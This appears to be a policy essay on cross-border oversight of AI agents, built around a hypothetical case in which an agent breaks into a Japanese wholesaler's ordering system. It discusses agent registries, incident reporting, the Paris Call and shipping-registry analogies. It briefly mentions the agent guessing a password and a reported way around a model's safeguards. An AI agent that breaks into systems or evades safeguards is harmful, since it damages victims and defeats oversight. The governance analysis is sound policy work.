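The concern came from another American company, which had warned the government that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Reporting worked in the sense that a warning from outside the developer reached an office with the power to act. But Anthropic disputed the evidence. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

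The Japanese wholesaler would welcome the speed of the order. But Japan could not have issued it, and the countries whose users lost access had no formal say in it.

### One register or twenty

Governments could require foreign agents to register before entering their markets. This would give each government a name and address without another state's help. According to Blycha and colleagues, some banks already block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. But if every country required registration, a shop selling in twenty countries might need twenty registrations, each with its own form and updates.

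Blycha and colleagues would instead give each agent a home registry, in the country where the person or company that created its entry is based. Other countries would verify the entry with that registry's public key (a code for checking digital signatures), which would be available from a published list of trusted registries. In the example, the wholesaler could refuse an agent with no valid registration, or ask Brazil's registrar who owned a registered one. This could have saved investigators the first steps of their search, though it would not have stopped the agent from guessing a password.

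Countries would have to recognise one another's registries. If twenty countries negotiated this in pairs, they would need 190 agreements, so a shared standard that each could join would be simpler. Choosing where to settle a disagreement about an agent's authority would still be difficult. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that picking one party's home system raises a question of neutrality, much like choosing a court for an international contract.

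*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes an identity system for China, notes that there are no mutual recognition agreements for agent identities yet. It predicts that the agent economy will split between countries with a strong rule of law and those without one, because countries with a strong rule of law should not reveal an agent's owner to the others without equivalent due process. That seems a sound reason to refuse some requests for names, but a registry could still confirm that an agent has an identifiable owner, or that its registration has been suspended, without releasing the name.

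Mutual recognition is also difficult because governments disagree about what agent identity rules are for. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent meeting the EU's transparency requirements may still violate China's labelling rules. Governments would probably find it easier to agree on ownership alone, since a registry can recognise another country's record of who owns an agent without accepting that the agent complies with local law.

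### A common form for incidents

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. If two countries received reports on the same break-in, officials could compare them more easily and might notice that both reports described one event.

But adopting a common form would not oblige anyone to complete it. In the candle case, only the wholesaler would clearly have something to file, and it might leave the details of the AI system blank. Governments would also need to require the developer and operator to report, and they would need permission to share those reports with one another. A shared case number would then be almost as useful as shared definitions, because each company could add what it knew to the same file.

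The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan led, has a reporting framework, launched in February 2025, in which participating developers publicly describe their AI practices. Japanese officials could use it to see how the Californian developer says it monitors agents, which would help them decide what records to request. The framework is voluntary, so the Brazilian operator would not have to describe how it supervises its shop. It also covers general practices rather than individual incidents.

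### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On November 9, 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its promises include sharing information and improving early warning systems, which the wholesaler's government would need. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) gives the full list of signatories, which does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta.

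Developers also promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties. An alert that arrived three months after a break-in would therefore miss no stated deadline. None of the four national governments in the candle case signed. Japan's prime minister took part in the discussions and called for more exchange on risk assessment, but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

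The call may still be useful if the companies act on it. A Californian developer that had signed it could warn Japan without waiting for a treaty. Governments could make this easier by each publishing one contact point and agreeing on what counts as urgent. The G20 might be a better place to extend the arrangement, because the United States, China, Brazil, Japan and the EU all belong to it. According to Libnanews, Britain plans to make AI a top priority of its G20 presidency in 2027.

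The United Nations has a much wider membership, but its work on AI governance is less advanced. Gokmen (2026) reported in *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay* that the UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members and that its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to meet in Geneva in July. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

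Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. His successor, who takes over in the new year, will have to do most of the negotiating. The article also calls international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead. That may be too pessimistic about incident alerts, since both countries can benefit from hearing about an agent loose on their networks. It is more convincing about independent oversight, which would require them to let outsiders examine their best models.

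### Moving to a lenient state

If a few countries adopt strict rules, developers or operators might move elsewhere. This is common in shipping, where an owner can register a vessel in a country with little connection to the business. That country, the flag state, is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over two-fifths of the world's shipping by tonnage, although owners based elsewhere control most of it.

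European countries with busy ports limit the damage from lax ship registries through a 1982 agreement known as the Paris Memorandum. Their maritime authorities inspect foreign ships in port, whatever flag they fly, and share the results. They detain unsafe ships and can ban repeat offenders. Ships from registries with poor records face more inspections, so an owner who chooses a lax registry can face delays and extra expense.

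The evidence is fairly encouraging. Inspectors under the agreement detained more than 9 percent of the ships they inspected in 2000, but only about 4 percent in recent years. Safety rules also tightened during that period, so inspections cannot explain the whole decline. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have generally performed well enough to appear on the agreement's list of low-risk flags. Owners moved to these registries in large numbers, but many of their ships still had to meet the standards of the ports they visited.

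Shipowners who can avoid strict ports can also avoid their inspections. Since 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers carrying sanctioned oil have used obscure or false registrations. Someone who operates an agent for theft is in a similar position, because they don't need access to respectable markets.

An ordinary operator has more to lose. Suppose the Brazilian shop makes $1 million a year in profit and could save $50,000 in compliance costs by moving its registration to a lenient country. The move would be profitable if buyers in stricter countries did not check its registration. But if they refused to deal with the shop and it lost more than 5 percent of its profit, it would be worse off.

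Moving abroad would be harder for a leading developer than for an operator. A developer needs specialised staff and vast amounts of computing power, and the EU's rules would still apply to any model it sold in the EU. An operator can set up a company abroad and rent another server in a day. Overseers should therefore worry more about operators moving.

### Whether a few large markets are enough

The shipping evidence supports the view that reporting need not be worldwide. If the United States and the EU both required reports, most leading developers outside China would fall under at least one set of rules. Cloud providers could extend the rules to operators by asking who they are and passing on urgent warnings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received just over 60 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, so an agreement with these three companies would cover a large share of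 rented computing. The June order showed how quickly a developer and a cloud provider can cut off access in every region.

This arrangement would work best for agents that rely on hosted models and large data centres. It would do less about downloaded models on private machines, or about providers in countries outside it. Smaller countries would also depend on governments that might act for their own reasons. Washington issued its order to protect American security interests as the administration saw them, and it might not give the same attention to a damaged ordering system in Japan.

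Governments within one large market may also disagree about the rules. No US federal statute yet overrides state AI laws in general. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors proposed in November that states should be able to keep stronger protections. If Congress instead set a weak national rule and blocked stricter state ones, developers in California would be leniently regulated without having to relocate.

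The United States and the EU could help other countries a good deal by requiring developers and cloud providers to notify the victim's government, as well as their own, when they learn that their systems were used in an attack abroad. In the candle case, Japan would then learn the operator's name as soon as the hosting company or the developer recognised the attack, without having to make three successive requests. The rule would need exceptions for governments that might misuse the information, and it would still depend on someone noticing what the agent had done.
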